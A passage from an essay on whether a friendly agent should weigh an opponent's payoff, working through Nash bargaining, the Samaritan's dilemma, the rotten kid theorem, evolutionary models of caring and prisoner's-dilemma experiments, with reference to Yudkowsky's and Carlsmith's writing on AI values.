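### Welfare and preferences

So far we have assumed that Column's preferences deserve some weight. They may not if Column is a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing. It has preferences, in the sense that it consistently steers towards outcomes with more paperclips, but it may have no *welfare*, meaning that nothing is good or bad for it.

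On one view, a friend should care only about welfare, and so would give no weight to the maximizer's paperclips, however large its λ. This view also makes the problem of scale less severe. In a discussion of Demski's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter notes that economists used "utility" to mean happiness until the early twentieth century. Another finds it much more plausible that we can compare happiness than that we can compare preferences. This second commenter contrasts a man under torture with a man enjoying *The Sopranos*, and mentions the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that health economists use to compare benefits to different patients. There seems to be a real difference in the two men's welfare to estimate, even if we don't know exactly how large it is.

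However, a friend who cares only about welfare can ignore what people most want. Suppose Row has some money to spend on Column and could either buy Column a good dinner or send the money to flood victims whom Column will never meet. Column would much prefer that the money go to the flood victims. If Row thinks only Column's enjoyment counts as Column's welfare, Row will buy the dinner and leave Column annoyed. Most people would think a good friend should give some weight to what Column wants.

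In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defends giving other agents' preferences "some sort of intrinsic weight". ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.) He thinks that if aliens don't want us to kill them, that is already a reason not to, even if their values are very different from ours. He also thinks we should help them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so, and that we shouldn't enslave or oppress them.

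Carlsmith rejects the extreme version of this view, on which morality consists entirely of satisfying everybody's preferences. It gives implausible results for sadists, for paperclip maximizers, and for people who don't exist yet but could. The anonymous commenter's friend has the same problem with sadists. If it counts a sadist's utility as its own, it has a reason to help the sadist torture someone whenever the sadist wants to enough. Counting happiness instead of preferences doesn't remove this problem, since the sadist may enjoy the torture.

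Carlsmith's alternative relies heavily on boundaries. He imagines a group of law-abiding people whose main hobby is filling their own homes and warehouses with paperclips. Liberal societies would normally leave them alone, even if everyone else thought the hobby was a waste of money. Carlsmith would tolerate the hobby, but not torture in somebody's backyard or an attempt to turn the neighbors into paperclips. He still thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all the resources humanity could ever reach became paperclips, even if nobody's rights were violated.

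Agents can respect each other's boundaries without measuring their utilities on a common scale. Row can refrain from killing Column without calculating how much Column's survival is worth in Row's units, and Column gains nothing by exaggerating that worth. Other questions do require some comparison. Carlsmith asks whether it would be right to tax rich paperclip-makers to help many poor people who want staples, and answering him means comparing the two groups. His advice to help others when doing so takes little from us also requires judging how much they gain for what we give up.

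Carlsmith is inclined to extend this respect even to AI systems that aren't conscious. He doubts that our present idea of consciousness is clear enough to carry so much moral weight. He imagines aliens who decide that humans don't matter because our minds lack a feature the aliens consider essential. We wouldn't want them to treat us on that basis, so we should be careful about doing the same to others. He tentatively suggests looking instead at how sophisticated a system's thinking is, how far it acts as an agent, and whether it would have been a good partner to cooperate with in other circumstances.

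The argument about aliens is a good reason to be cautious when we don't know whether a system has feelings. It is less convincing when we stipulate that the system has none, as Yudkowsky does for his maximizer, because we then can't hurt it by mistake. A friend could still give the maximizer's wishes a little weight out of respect for agents in general, though not enough to change what humanity prefers in that dilemma.

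### Two meanings of "friendly"

The anonymous commenter may have been thinking of "Friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky often uses, when describing what an agent must do "to actually be friendly". But the Friendly AI in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* is on humanity's side because it has humane values, and it doesn't have to be friendly to its opponent. The commenter's claim is therefore false in Yudkowsky's sense of "friendly", unless humane values require concern for every opponent.

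Humane values may require an agent to give some weight to another agent's utility. Carlsmith describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asks Lex Fridman to imagine escaping from a computer run by aliens with very different values. Yudkowsky accepts that Fridman is presumably "nice" and wouldn't slaughter all the aliens on his way out. If this kind of niceness is part of humane values, a Friendly AI should have it too.

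People disagree about whose utility should count. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely advanced AI, if its makers were confident they could align it, should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought things through. He argued that the programmers should include everyone's wishes, not just their own, partly for fairness and partly to avoid being jerks. Carlsmith observes that the proposal gives direct influence only to humans. He thinks the same reasons would plausibly support including AI systems with very different values, if they mattered morally, were at least as intelligent as humans and already shared the world with us. If having different values from ours were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many people.

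## Whether caring about the opponent invites exploitation

Suppose Row has decided how much weight to give Column's payoff, and Column knows that weight. Column can then demand more without needing to exaggerate, because it knows that Row doesn't want Column to go without.

### Dividing ten units with a selfish opponent

Row and Column can divide 10 units if they agree on the shares, and neither gets anything if they don't. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Nash derived it from the conditions that bargainers shouldn't pass up a deal both would prefer, and that they should gain equally if their positions are identical. The result also shouldn't change if somebody measures one side's utility in different units, or removes deals the bargainers wouldn't have chosen anyway. Economists often use the solution to predict what two equally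 skilled bargainers will settle for. Two selfish bargainers get 5 units each, because 5 × 5 is larger than the product for any other split.

Now suppose Row has a caring weight of λ and Column is still selfish. If Column gets y units, Row's utility is (10 − y) + λy, which equals 10 − (1 − λ)y, and Column's utility is y. The product is

y × [10 − (1 − λ)y],

which rises until y reaches 5/(1 − λ) and then falls. When λ is ½, Column's share reaches 10 units, and it can't go any higher.

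| Row's λ | Column's share | Row's share | Row's utility | Row's utility from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

Row gets nothing when λ is ½, even though it still values a unit for itself twice as much as a unit for Column, because it now has more to lose if talks fail. It would lose Column's share as well as its own, so even a deal that leaves it with no units is worth 5 to it, while no deal is worth 0.

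Dividing Row's utility by 1 − λ shows why the loss is total. This doesn't change the outcome, because Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units of utility. Row's utility becomes 10/(1 − λ) − y, so each unit that goes to Column takes one point from Row. The two therefore share a fixed total of 10/(1 − λ) points, and the rule gives each half. When λ is ½, the total is 20, so Column's half is all 10 units, and Row's half consists entirely of the value it places on Column having them.

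If Column cares too, with a weight of μ, the same calculation gives Column

5 + 5 × [λ/(1 − λ) − μ/(1 − μ)]

units, as long as both weights are below 1 and the answer is between 0 and 10. Equal weights produce an even split. With a λ of ½ and a μ of ¼, Column gets 8.33. So Row loses units because it cares *more* than Column does, and two people who care equally don't have this problem.

Row also keeps something if extra units matter less to people who already have many. In the earlier example with 100 units, where each side's pleasure is the square root of its share, a Row with a λ of ½ gets 28 units from a selfish Column. With a λ of 1, Row gets only 15, even though its preferred split is 50 each.

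Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, shows without assuming Nash's rule that caring removes some of the divisions bargainers might agree on and never adds any. If a wife cares about her husband and he is selfish, they won't settle on a division that gives her more than she thinks best, since both would prefer one that gives him more. In the example with 100 units, a Row with a λ of ½ most prefers to give Column 20, so divisions that give Column less than 20 drop out, but the divisions that are worst for Row all remain.

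Caring about the opponent can leave an agent with less, but this may be a good thing when that agent is the stronger side. Pollak notes that for much of the nineteenth century, wives in England and the United States couldn't own property, and the law favored fathers in custody disputes. Models of selfish bargaining predict that these wives would do very badly. Pollak thinks many did better because their husbands cared about them, though he doesn't measure how often this happened. A husband who gave up part of his legal advantage was hardly exploited, even though he got less than a selfish man would have.

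### Unselfish reasons to be firm

The anonymous commenter thought that a friendly agent could use penalties to push others towards better outcomes. Whether it should depends on how likely the penalties are to work.

Suppose Row has a λ of 1 and faces an opponent that would defect in all four rounds of the post's game unless punished. If Row cooperates throughout, Row gets 0 points and Column gets 20, an outcome Row values at 20. Row would value mutual cooperation at 24 and mutual defection at 16. Row could instead adopt a policy of answering defection with defection, and let opponents read it in Row's source code before the first round. If a fraction *q* of opponents respond by cooperating, the policy is worth 24*q* + 16(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 20 if *q* is more than ½. A friend that wants only the largest total should therefore punish defectors if it expects most of them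 to cooperate in response.

The lopsided deal, in which Row gets 9 points and Column gets 14, is harder to refuse if Row is a friend, because Row then values it at 23, the sum of both payoffs. Suppose that if Row refuses, Column accepts 12 each with probability *q*, and otherwise talks fail and each gets 8. Refusing is then worth 24*q* + 16(1 − *q*) to a friend, so Row should refuse only if *q* is more than 7/8. A selfish Row compares 9 with 12*q* + 8(1 − *q*) and should refuse if *q* is more than 1/4.

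| Row's λ | Chance of success needed to answer defection with defection | Chance of success needed to refuse 9 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1/4 |
| ½ | None | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| 1.5 | Not even certainty is enough | Not even certainty is enough |

Yudkowsky's main reason for refusing was that other agents would otherwise offer nothing better. This reason also carries less weight when Row cares about its opponent. A selfish Row that refuses loses 1 point now and gains 3 from every later opponent that offers 12 each instead of 9 for Row and 14 for itself, so one such opponent is enough to justify the refusal. A Row with a λ of 1 loses 7 now and gains only 1 from each later opponent, so it needs more than seven of them.

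Milder penalties suit a friend better. If Row accepts the deal that gives it 9 and Column 14 only two-thirds of the time, as one commenter's method allows, Column gains nothing by insisting on it, and Row needs a *q* of only 7/10. If Row instead falls back to a deal that gives it 10 and Column 11, as on Yudkowsky's lists, it needs a *q* of 2/3. Both penalties make an unfair demand unprofitable, and they waste less when Column refuses to back down.

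### Why Column may not believe the threat

All these calculations assume that Row will carry out its threat. But once Column has defected, a Row with a λ of 1 values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 4. If Column expects Row to act on this preference, it will ignore the threat.

Repeating the game four times doesn't help if Row can't commit itself. Row will cooperate in the last round whatever has happened, so it has no reason to punish Column in the round before, and the same applies to each earlier round. This is the same backward reasoning that undermines cooperation between selfish players. Column ends up with 20 points and Row with none.

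Selfish agents also have trouble carrying out their threats, although they gain less by giving in. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* mentions zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some of which let a player extort points from an opponent. The opponent does best by always cooperating, even though it still gets fewer points than the extorter, so an agent that always makes the selfishly best reply also gives in.

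James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* describes how generosity can invite exploitation. A Samaritan gives money to a man in need, hoping he will find work, but he takes the money and doesn't. If she stopped giving, he would have to work, but first she would have to watch him go hungry. Buchanan called the ability to endure this strategic courage. According to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics publication, he thought people had become too "soft" for it because they compare only the immediate pain with the immediate benefit.

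Row is in a slightly worse position than this Samaritan, whose beneficiary works once she stops helping because he has no other way to eat. A selfish Column would keep defecting even if Row stopped cooperating. To change that, Row needs Column to believe that Row will cooperate again if Column cooperates first.

Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, point out that Buchanan made no assumption about why the Samaritan helps. They add altruism to his model and find that it can produce the dilemma only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back. However, a preprint of the same work, *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, concludes that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. This agrees with the post's game, where a higher λ makes punishing Column less attractive.

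Buchanan hoped that people could follow an "ethic of personal responsibility" and help only those who make an effort, even when refusing is painful. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, describe another of his remedies, handing welfare programs to institutions so that nobody has to be personally involved in the decision. Koboldt, in *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior*, analyses the moves by which a Samaritan might change the beneficiary's incentives. An agent whose opponents can read its source code has an easier solution, because it can write the rule into the code. If they can't read the code, it has to convince them some other way that it will follow the rule.

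Some payoffs make commitment unnecessary. In the earlier game with a temptation payoff of 3.5, a friend with a λ of 1 prefers to defect against a defector anyway, so Column can believe the threat.

### When a selfish beneficiary behaves well

Dughera and Marciano report in *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma* that studies of one-sided altruism usually reach one of three conclusions: the altruist gets egoists to cooperate, the altruism disappears, or the egoists exploit it. The best-known argument for the first conclusion is the *rotten kid theorem*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1974.

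*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom 2005) describes a family whose head cares about everyone in it and is rich enough to give money to all of them. Each member chooses what to do, which determines how much the family earns, and the head then divides the total as he thinks best. If he gives each member more whenever the total is larger, a selfish child gets the most money by doing whatever makes the family richest. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom 1989) points out that this works without the head committing to rewards beforehand, as long as he acts on his feelings when he divides the money.

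The theorem can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Row already has 10 points when it plays a single round of the post's game, and can give points to Column afterwards. Each player's pleasure is the square root of its points, and Row has a λ of 1, so Row will give Column enough to make their points equal. If both cooperate, Row has 13 points and Column has 3 before the gift, and each has 8 after it. If only Column defects, Row has 10 and Column has 5 before the gift, and each has 7½ after it. A selfish Column therefore cooperates without being threatened.

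Row needs enough points to give away. If Row started with only 3, Column would get 4½ by cooperating but could keep 5 by defecting. Row must start with more than 4 points if its λ is 1, and more than 19 if its λ is ½, because at ½ it wants Column to have only a fifth of the total. Caring more gives Row more influence over Column here, although it lost Row units in Nash's bargain.

The result also depends on what the beneficiary wants. Suppose Row has 100 units and Column can earn 20 by doing a job whose unpleasantness is like losing 15. If Row makes their money equal, Column gets 60 by working, which feels like 45, or 50 by staying at home. Column stays at home, although the job pays more than enough to make up for the discomfort. If Row instead makes them equally well off after counting the discomfort, Column takes the job, because each then ends up with the equivalent of 52½. This is a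 reason to count the opponent's *utility*, as the commenter suggested, when the two players' utilities can be compared.

Bergstrom found that for the theorem to hold in general, the head must face the same rate of exchange between one child's utility and another's, whatever the children do. A child's utility then has the form A × money + B, where everybody's actions can affect A and B but A must be the same for every child. The unpleasant job meets this condition because it only changes B. The theorem can fail if free time makes money more enjoyable, since a child can then get more money from the head by being idle. A child may also gain from something that makes the whole family poorer, if it means the head needs less money to please that child than a sibling.

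Biologists have had a similar argument. Richard Alexander held that natural selection favors offspring who do what is best for the family's reproduction, and Richard Dawkins replied that offspring value a sibling's reproductive success only half as much as their own. Bergstrom reports that Alexander conceded this but answered that parents can impose their will because they are bigger and stronger.

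Becker's model gives the head a similar advantage by restricting what everyone else may do. Pollak notes that it allows no bargaining, threats or commitments, so a selfish wife can't turn down her husband's gift in the hope of a better one. He asks what would happen if she could demand a large sum and commit herself to refusing anything less. Column is in this position in Yudkowsky's post, where it can insist on 14 points and rely on Row's concern for it to get them. The rotten kid theorem therefore doesn't show that Row is safe from exploitation there.

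### Whether nice guys finish last

The theorem also fails when people can choose when to spend. Suppose Row and Column each have 100 units to last them two years. Each gets pleasure equal to the square root of what it spends in a year, and Row has a λ of 1. In the second year, Row will share what it has left so that they have equal amounts. Column knows this and spends all 100 in the first year. Row expects this, so it spends only 33 in the first year, saves 67, and gives Column half of that in the second.

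Column has spent 133 units, most of them in the first year, and its total pleasure is 15.8. If it had spread the same 133 evenly, its pleasure would have been 16.3. Row would have had just as much for itself and been happier for Column. Both would gain if Row could promise a gift of exactly 33 in the second year, however much Column had spent.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that such losses are common enough to undermine the usual view that altruism makes groups and families work better. They say altruism often makes people exploitable, and the resulting behavior can leave everybody worse off, including the person who takes advantage. They add that the altruist may also do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. In the example, Row might put its savings into something it can't sell when Column runs out of money.

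They also argue that altruists find it hard to enforce agreements because they hate to punish anyone who breaks them. The post's game shows when this is a problem. Suppose the game has no known last round and Row threatens to follow GRIM. If Row's λ is ½, Column should believe the threat, because Row prefers to defect against a defector. If Row's λ is above 2/3, Row prefers to cooperate with a defector, so the threat is no longer believable. A Row with a λ of ½ can therefore get a selfish Column to cooperate, for a total of 6 points a round. A Row with a λ of 1 may have to settle for a total of 5, all of which goes to Column, and this is worse even by that Row's own standard, which counts both players' points equally.

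But a friend with a λ of 1 can escape this if it has a reputation to protect. Suppose that after Column defects, Row defects in the next round while Column makes amends by cooperating, and then both return to cooperation. If Row ever skips this punishment, Column concludes that Row is soft and defects from then on. Punishing lowers the total by 1 point in that round (5 instead of 6), but it preserves cooperation, which raises the total by 1 in every later round (6 instead of 5), so Row has good reason to punish if it expects at least one later round. For a selfish Column, cooperating and making amends are worthwhile if each round has at least a 2/3 chance of leading to another, as with GRIM.

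This arrangement is an equilibrium, but so is one where Row always cooperates and Column always defects. Column's beliefs about Row determine which equilibrium they reach. Strategic courage therefore depends partly on what Row did in earlier rounds, because a friend that has given in many times will find it hard to persuade anyone that it has changed.

### Whether a willing loser is exploited

The commenter could object that a friend who gladly gives up points isn't being exploited. *Sado-masochism in Buchanan’s Samaritan’s Dilemma* similarly argues that there is no dilemma once the Samaritan's altruism passes a certain threshold. She helps and the beneficiary stays idle, but both are satisfied, and neither could do better without making the other worse off. ProMarket's article accepts that the dilemma disappears if the Samaritan gets enough satisfaction from the beneficiary's gain. It adds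 that one of them still does all the work, and that this inequality was what Buchanan objected to.

Yudkowsky's definition of "exploitable" doesn't depend on how Row feels about the deals it accepts. We can use it to predict what Column will demand, but not to decide whether Row has any reason to mind. To decide that, we have to compare what happened with what Row would have preferred.

| What Column takes advantage of | Row's material payoff | Row's utility | Total material payoff |
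|---|---|---|---|
| Row's λ of ½ when they divide 10 units (all to Column instead of 5 each) | 5 → 0 | 7.5 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| Row's λ of 1 when they divide 10 units (all to Column instead of 5 each) | 5 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Row's λ of 1 in the lopsided deal (9 and 14 instead of 12 each) | 12 → 9 | 24 → 23 | 24 → 23 |
| Row's λ of 1 over four rounds (Column always defects instead of cooperating) | 12 → 0 | 24 → 20 | 24 → 20 |

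When they divide 10 units, a Row with a λ of 1 doesn't care who gets them, so it seems wrong to say that Column has harmed it. A Row with a λ of ½ would prefer an even split. It accepts the deal only because the alternative is nothing, and Column has used Row's concern for it to get an outcome that Row likes less. This is exploitation in the ordinary sense, even though Row agrees to the deal and no units are wasted.

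In the four-round game, Row approves of its own cooperation but not of Column's defection. It prefers 20 to 16, so it would cooperate again even if Column were certain to defect. But it also prefers 24 to 20, and only Column's choice keeps it from getting 24. Similarly, a parent may be glad to have paid her grown-up son's debts and still object to his gambling.

Sometimes the commenter's friend has nothing to complain about, and Yudkowsky's rule against exploitation then requires it to protect something it doesn't value. If Row doesn't care which player has the points, it would be strange to tell it to risk 7 points of the total to keep 3 more for itself. The commenter is right to reject the rule as a universal test of good sense, though the rule works better for agents that care how much they themselves get.

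However, an agreement between Row and Column can harm people who had no say in it. In the case of Bergstrom's rotten kid, for example, the parents have less left to spend on the kid's sibling. Property rights raise the same problem. ProMarket's article describes Buchanan's worry that owners won't punish a thief when enforcement costs them more than the theft. Each owner's choice may be sensible, but the thief goes on to rob other people.

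Yudkowsky's example with pushovers has the same problem. A friend with a λ of 1 loses nothing by accepting Column's claim to 103 of the 200 points, because the total doesn't change. But when there are almost enough pushovers to make such claims profitable, one more friend who gives in could be enough, and every agent that stands firm against Column would then be worse off. A friend has to count that loss if it cares about everybody and not only about Column.

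## What evolutionary models and human experiments show

Natural selection should favor agents that end up with more, and caring about an opponent can leave an agent with less. It is therefore puzzling that people care about each other, and that some will help a partner who has just defected on them. One way to study this is to let the weight agents put on each other's payoffs evolve.

### Concern that pays for itself

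In the *indirect evolutionary approach* from economics, each agent inherits a caring weight λ and acts to maximize its own utility, but reproduces according to its material payoff. A weight therefore spreads if the agents who have it collect more material payoff than the others.

A caring agent can come out ahead if others know that it cares and change their behavior as a result. For example, suppose two people work on a joint project, one for x hours and the other for y. The first gets a material payoff of x × (6 + y/2 − x), and the second gets y × (6 + x/2 − y), so each person's work is worth more to her when her partner works longer. Two selfish partners work 4 hours each and get 16 each. If one of them has a λ of 1/3, she works a little longer for her partner's sake. A selfish partner who knows this also works longer, because her own work is now worth more to her.

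| | Her material payoff | Her partner's |
|---|---|---|
| Both are selfish | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| She has a λ of 1/3, and her selfish partner knows it | 16.07 | 16.74 |
| She has a λ of 1/3, but her selfish partner thinks she is selfish | 15.89 | 16.67 |
| Both have a λ of 1/3 | 16.88 | 16.88 |
| Both have a λ of 1 | 18.00 | 18.00 |

In a selfish population, a rare person with a λ of 1/3 gets 16.07 while nearly everyone else gets 16, so her type spreads, even though each selfish partner gains more from meeting her than she does. Once everyone has a λ of 1/3, a selfish newcomer gets only 16.74 while the others get 16.88. Full concern, a λ of 1, would be better for everyone, but it doesn't last because a selfish newcomer to such a population gets 18.37.

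If we replace the ½ in both payoffs with k, the weight that lasts becomes k/(2 − k). When k is negative, each person's work makes the other's less valuable, as with two rival shops, and the weight that lasts is also negative. When k is −½, for example, the weight is −1/5, so natural selection favors people who will give up a little of their own payoff to make a rival worse off.

People who acquire a λ of 1/3 in this way are friendly in the commenter's sense. They work the extra time for their partner's sake, even though their concern exists because it benefited their ancestors.

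### Which weights survive in the prisoner's dilemma

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, apply the same method to games with two moves. Their simulation starts with 10,000 selfish players. One in a thousand offspring gets a new random caring weight, and the rest inherit their parent's. Players are paired at random for a single round. Both know each other's weights, and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted by those weights.

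A player needs some minimum λ to cooperate with a cooperator and another to cooperate with a defector. If the second is higher, a player whose λ is between the two returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Salahshour and Couzin find that caring evolves in the prisoner's dilemma only when such players are possible, which requires R + P to be larger than T + S. With T at 5, P at 1 and S at 0, cooperation evolved only when R was above 4.

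The earlier game with a temptation payoff of 3.5 meets this condition, because R + P is 5 and T + S is 3.5. The post's game narrowly fails it, because both sums are 5. Both thresholds in the post's game are 2/3, so a player either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone, and the defectors always get more. In this model, natural selection would therefore eliminate the commenter's friend in the game that prompted the comment.

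Even when agents evolve to care about their opponents' payoffs, no single weight on those payoffs stays dominant. Conditional cooperators limit the spread of defectors by refusing to cooperate with them. Once defectors are rare, unconditional cooperators do better than conditional ones, which sometimes fail to cooperate with each other. But as unconditional cooperators multiply, defectors exploit them and spread again.

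The conditional cooperators fail because of an odd assumption in the simulation, that players randomise when their game has several equilibria. In the game with a temptation of 3.5, two friends with a λ of 1 would each cooperate only one time in six, although both prefer mutual cooperation and both know it. Salahshour and Couzin report similar results when players instead settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, so the main finding doesn't seem to depend on this assumption.

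They also tried a stag hunt and a game of Chicken. In the stag hunt, natural selection produced a population that always cooperates, since mutual cooperation gives each player the highest payoff. In Chicken, λ settled at the lowest level at which a player always cooperates, which would be ½ with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. When two players have a lower λ, they sometimes both defect and so both do badly, while selfish opponents exploit players with a higher λ. If players never randomise, though, the population in Chicken fills up with players like the half-friend described earlier, who cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

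In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players take over when R is below 4 and keep coming back when R is above 4. Salahshour and Couzin therefore overstate their results when they claim that agents with evolved concern solve all the known strategic problems of games with two players and two moves.

### When nobody can see who cares

All these results assume that players know each other's caring weights. Salahshour and Couzin call this assumption crucial and leave uncertainty about other people's weights to later work.

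In the joint project, a partner who thinks that the caring person is selfish has no reason to work longer, so her extra work lowers her own payoff from 16 to 15.89. If partners recognise her some of the time, and she can tell when they do, a λ of 1/3 leaves her better off than being selfish only if they recognise her in at least 63% of meetings, compared with 19% for a λ of 0.1. Weak sympathy can therefore evolve among people who read each other too poorly for stronger sympathy to evolve.

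Cooperation can also evolve without recognition if players tend to meet their own kind, as relatives often do. Suppose that in the post's game, a share σ of each player's meetings are with its own kind and the rest are with the general population. A rare cooperator among defectors averages 3σ points and the defectors get 2, so cooperation spreads if σ is more than 2/3. Under the same condition, a rare defector among cooperators averages 2σ + 5(1 − σ) points, which is less than the cooperators' 3, so defection doesn't spread.

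A player who follows a moral rule could make the same calculation. In *Homo moralis*, a model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, people give some weight to a version of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. A player's utility is 1 − κ times the material payoff her move actually brings her, plus κ times the payoff she would get if the other player made the same move. When κ equals σ, her utility from each move equals the average payoff in the calculation above, so she chooses what natural selection would favor, even if nobody can see her motives.

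But she isn't a friend, because neither part of her utility includes the other player's payoff. In the game with a temptation of 3.5, someone with a κ of 1 cooperates with a defector, because if everyone did as she does, cooperating would give each player 3 points and defecting only 2. A friend with a λ of 1 refuses to cooperate, because the defector would gain less than the friend would lose.

### Cooperating with a known defector

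The commenter's claim is about what a friend should do for an opponent who defects, and a few experiments have put people in that position. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, Batson and Ahmad (2001) told 60 undergraduate women that the other player had already defected, then had them play the game once. Of the women induced to feel empathy for that player, 45% cooperated, compared with 5% of the others.

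The difference is large, but the experiment was small. The percentages fit a split of 40 women without the empathy treatment and 20 with it, rather than two groups of 30. That split would mean that two women cooperated in the first group and nine in the second. With a group of 20, the true rate of cooperation after the empathy treatment could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The participants were also all female students who made one choice each, so the results are weak evidence about how often people in general would cooperate in this situation.

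Spanish students without such a treatment almost never cooperated while expecting their partner to defect. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, first measured the altruism of 162 students by letting each share €10 with a stranger. The students then played ten single-round games against changing partners, and said before each one whether they expected their partner to cooperate. Students who had given little cooperated while expecting defection in 1.5% of all their decisions (about 13 of 880), and those who had given more did so in 2.8% (about 21 of 740). The rates would be somewhat higher as a share of only the decisions in which students expected defection.

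Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues explain that even a generous student would find it hard to cooperate with a defector. The more generous group had given away about €4 of their €10 on average, but cooperating with a defector meant giving up €10 and getting nothing. This explanation leaves out the partner's €18 gain. A student who gave her partner's euros a constant weight of 0.56 or more would have cooperated.

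The explanation works better if each extra euro matters less to someone who already has more. If a student's pleasure is the square root of the money she gets, and she gives away 4 of her 10 euros, her λ is about 0.8. In this game, she would cooperate with a cooperator, which gives them €20 each. She would defect on a defector, because she would rather they each got €10 than get nothing while her partner got €28. A friend with a λ of 1 would make the same choices, so defecting on a defector isn't good evidence that someone doesn't care about the other player.

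In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) found that the first player's move influenced cooperation more than anything else they studied. They concluded that people were reciprocating rather than showing unconditional altruism. People reciprocated less when it meant giving up more.

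Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, asked 96 students in Zürich how they would reply to each possible first move. Forty-seven percent would cooperate if the first player cooperated, and 16% would if the first player defected. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, used the same method online with Americans, in eight games with different payoffs. Of the 138 people who started, 106 finished. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, repeated the experiment with students at Nottingham, 143 of whom finished.

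| Experiment | Situation | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Batson and Ahmad, without induced empathy | Knew the other had defected | 5% |
| Batson and Ahmad, with induced empathy | Knew the other had defected | 45% |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, less generous students | Expected defection | 1.5% of all decisions |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, more generous students | Expected defection | 2.8% of all decisions |
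| Miettinen and colleagues | Planned a reply to defection | 16% |
| Gächter and colleagues | Planned a reply to defection | 17% |
| Baader and colleagues, Nottingham students | Planned a reply to defection | 10% |

Gächter and colleagues write in their introduction that people in earlier sequential experiments "hardly ever" cooperated in response to defection. This understates both the rate in Zürich and the 17% in their own results. But 6 of the 15 people in Zürich who would cooperate with a defector would also defect on a cooperator, so they don't look much like friends. They may have been confused, or had middling caring weights like the half-friend's.

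### Do people have a fixed caring weight?

Across the eight games, Gächter and colleagues found that 13% of people always defected and 13% always copied the first player's move. The other 74% changed their strategy at least once, and nobody cooperated unconditionally in all eight games. It might seem that most people have no stable concern for others, but a person with a fixed λ would change strategy too. Four of the games show this for a λ of ½:

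| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | λ needed with a cooperator | λ needed with a defector | What a player with a λ of ½ does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.21 | 0.45 | Always cooperates |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Does the opposite of the first player |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.22 | 1.80 | Copies the first player |
| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Always defects |

Nobody always cooperated, but that doesn't rule out equal concern either. A player would need a λ of at least 1.8 to cooperate with a defector in every game, so a player with equal concern (a λ of 1) would sometimes refuse.

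People's replies to cooperators changed with the payoffs roughly as a fixed weight λ would predict. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or hurt the other player more. Their replies to defectors fit this pattern less well. If λ were fixed, many more people should have cooperated with a defector in the first two games of the table than in the last two, but Baader and colleagues found no such systematic change.

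Their second study suggests why. In it, 97 pairs of students played 64 games in which the second player never ended up with less than the first. The researchers could estimate caring weights for 70 of the second players, who on average gave 41% of the total weight to the other player's payoff and 59% to their own, a λ of about 0.7. The first players gave the other's payoff an average weight of −11%, a λ of about −0.1. Individuals varied widely, and some first players did care about a partner who was ahead of them.

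If we apply these averages to the post's game, a player values mutual cooperation at 3 and defecting on a cooperator at 0.59 × 5, or 2.95, so she narrowly prefers to cooperate. If the other player has defected, cooperating leaves her with 0 points to the defector's 5. She values that outcome at −0.55 and mutual defection at 2, so she defects. People may thus reward cooperators and refuse defectors partly because they care less about somebody who is doing better than they are.

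They may also resent the defection itself. Baader and colleagues checked whether second players cared more about a first player who had given up more by cooperating, and only four of the 68 they could test did. But we can learn little about resentment from this test, because the experimenters fixed defection as the reply to defection and second players chose only how to reply to cooperation. In the journal version of the paper, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation depends on the payoffs people face as well as their concern for others, and isn't a fixed trait.

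Miettinen and colleagues compared several models, using what each student in Zürich had said about other people's likely choices. Pure selfishness fitted about 28% of the students' behavior, and a constant positive weight on the other player's payoff, which is the commenter's formula, fitted 44%. A model in which the weight depends on who is ahead fitted 82%, and *Homo moralis* fitted 83%. These figures aren't a fair ranking by themselves, because more flexible models fit data more easily. In further tests that allowed for this, the model based on who is ahead was usually among the best, though *Homo moralis* sometimes did better. Weibull, who helped devise *Homo moralis*, was one of the researchers.

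### Why people cooperate when they will meet again

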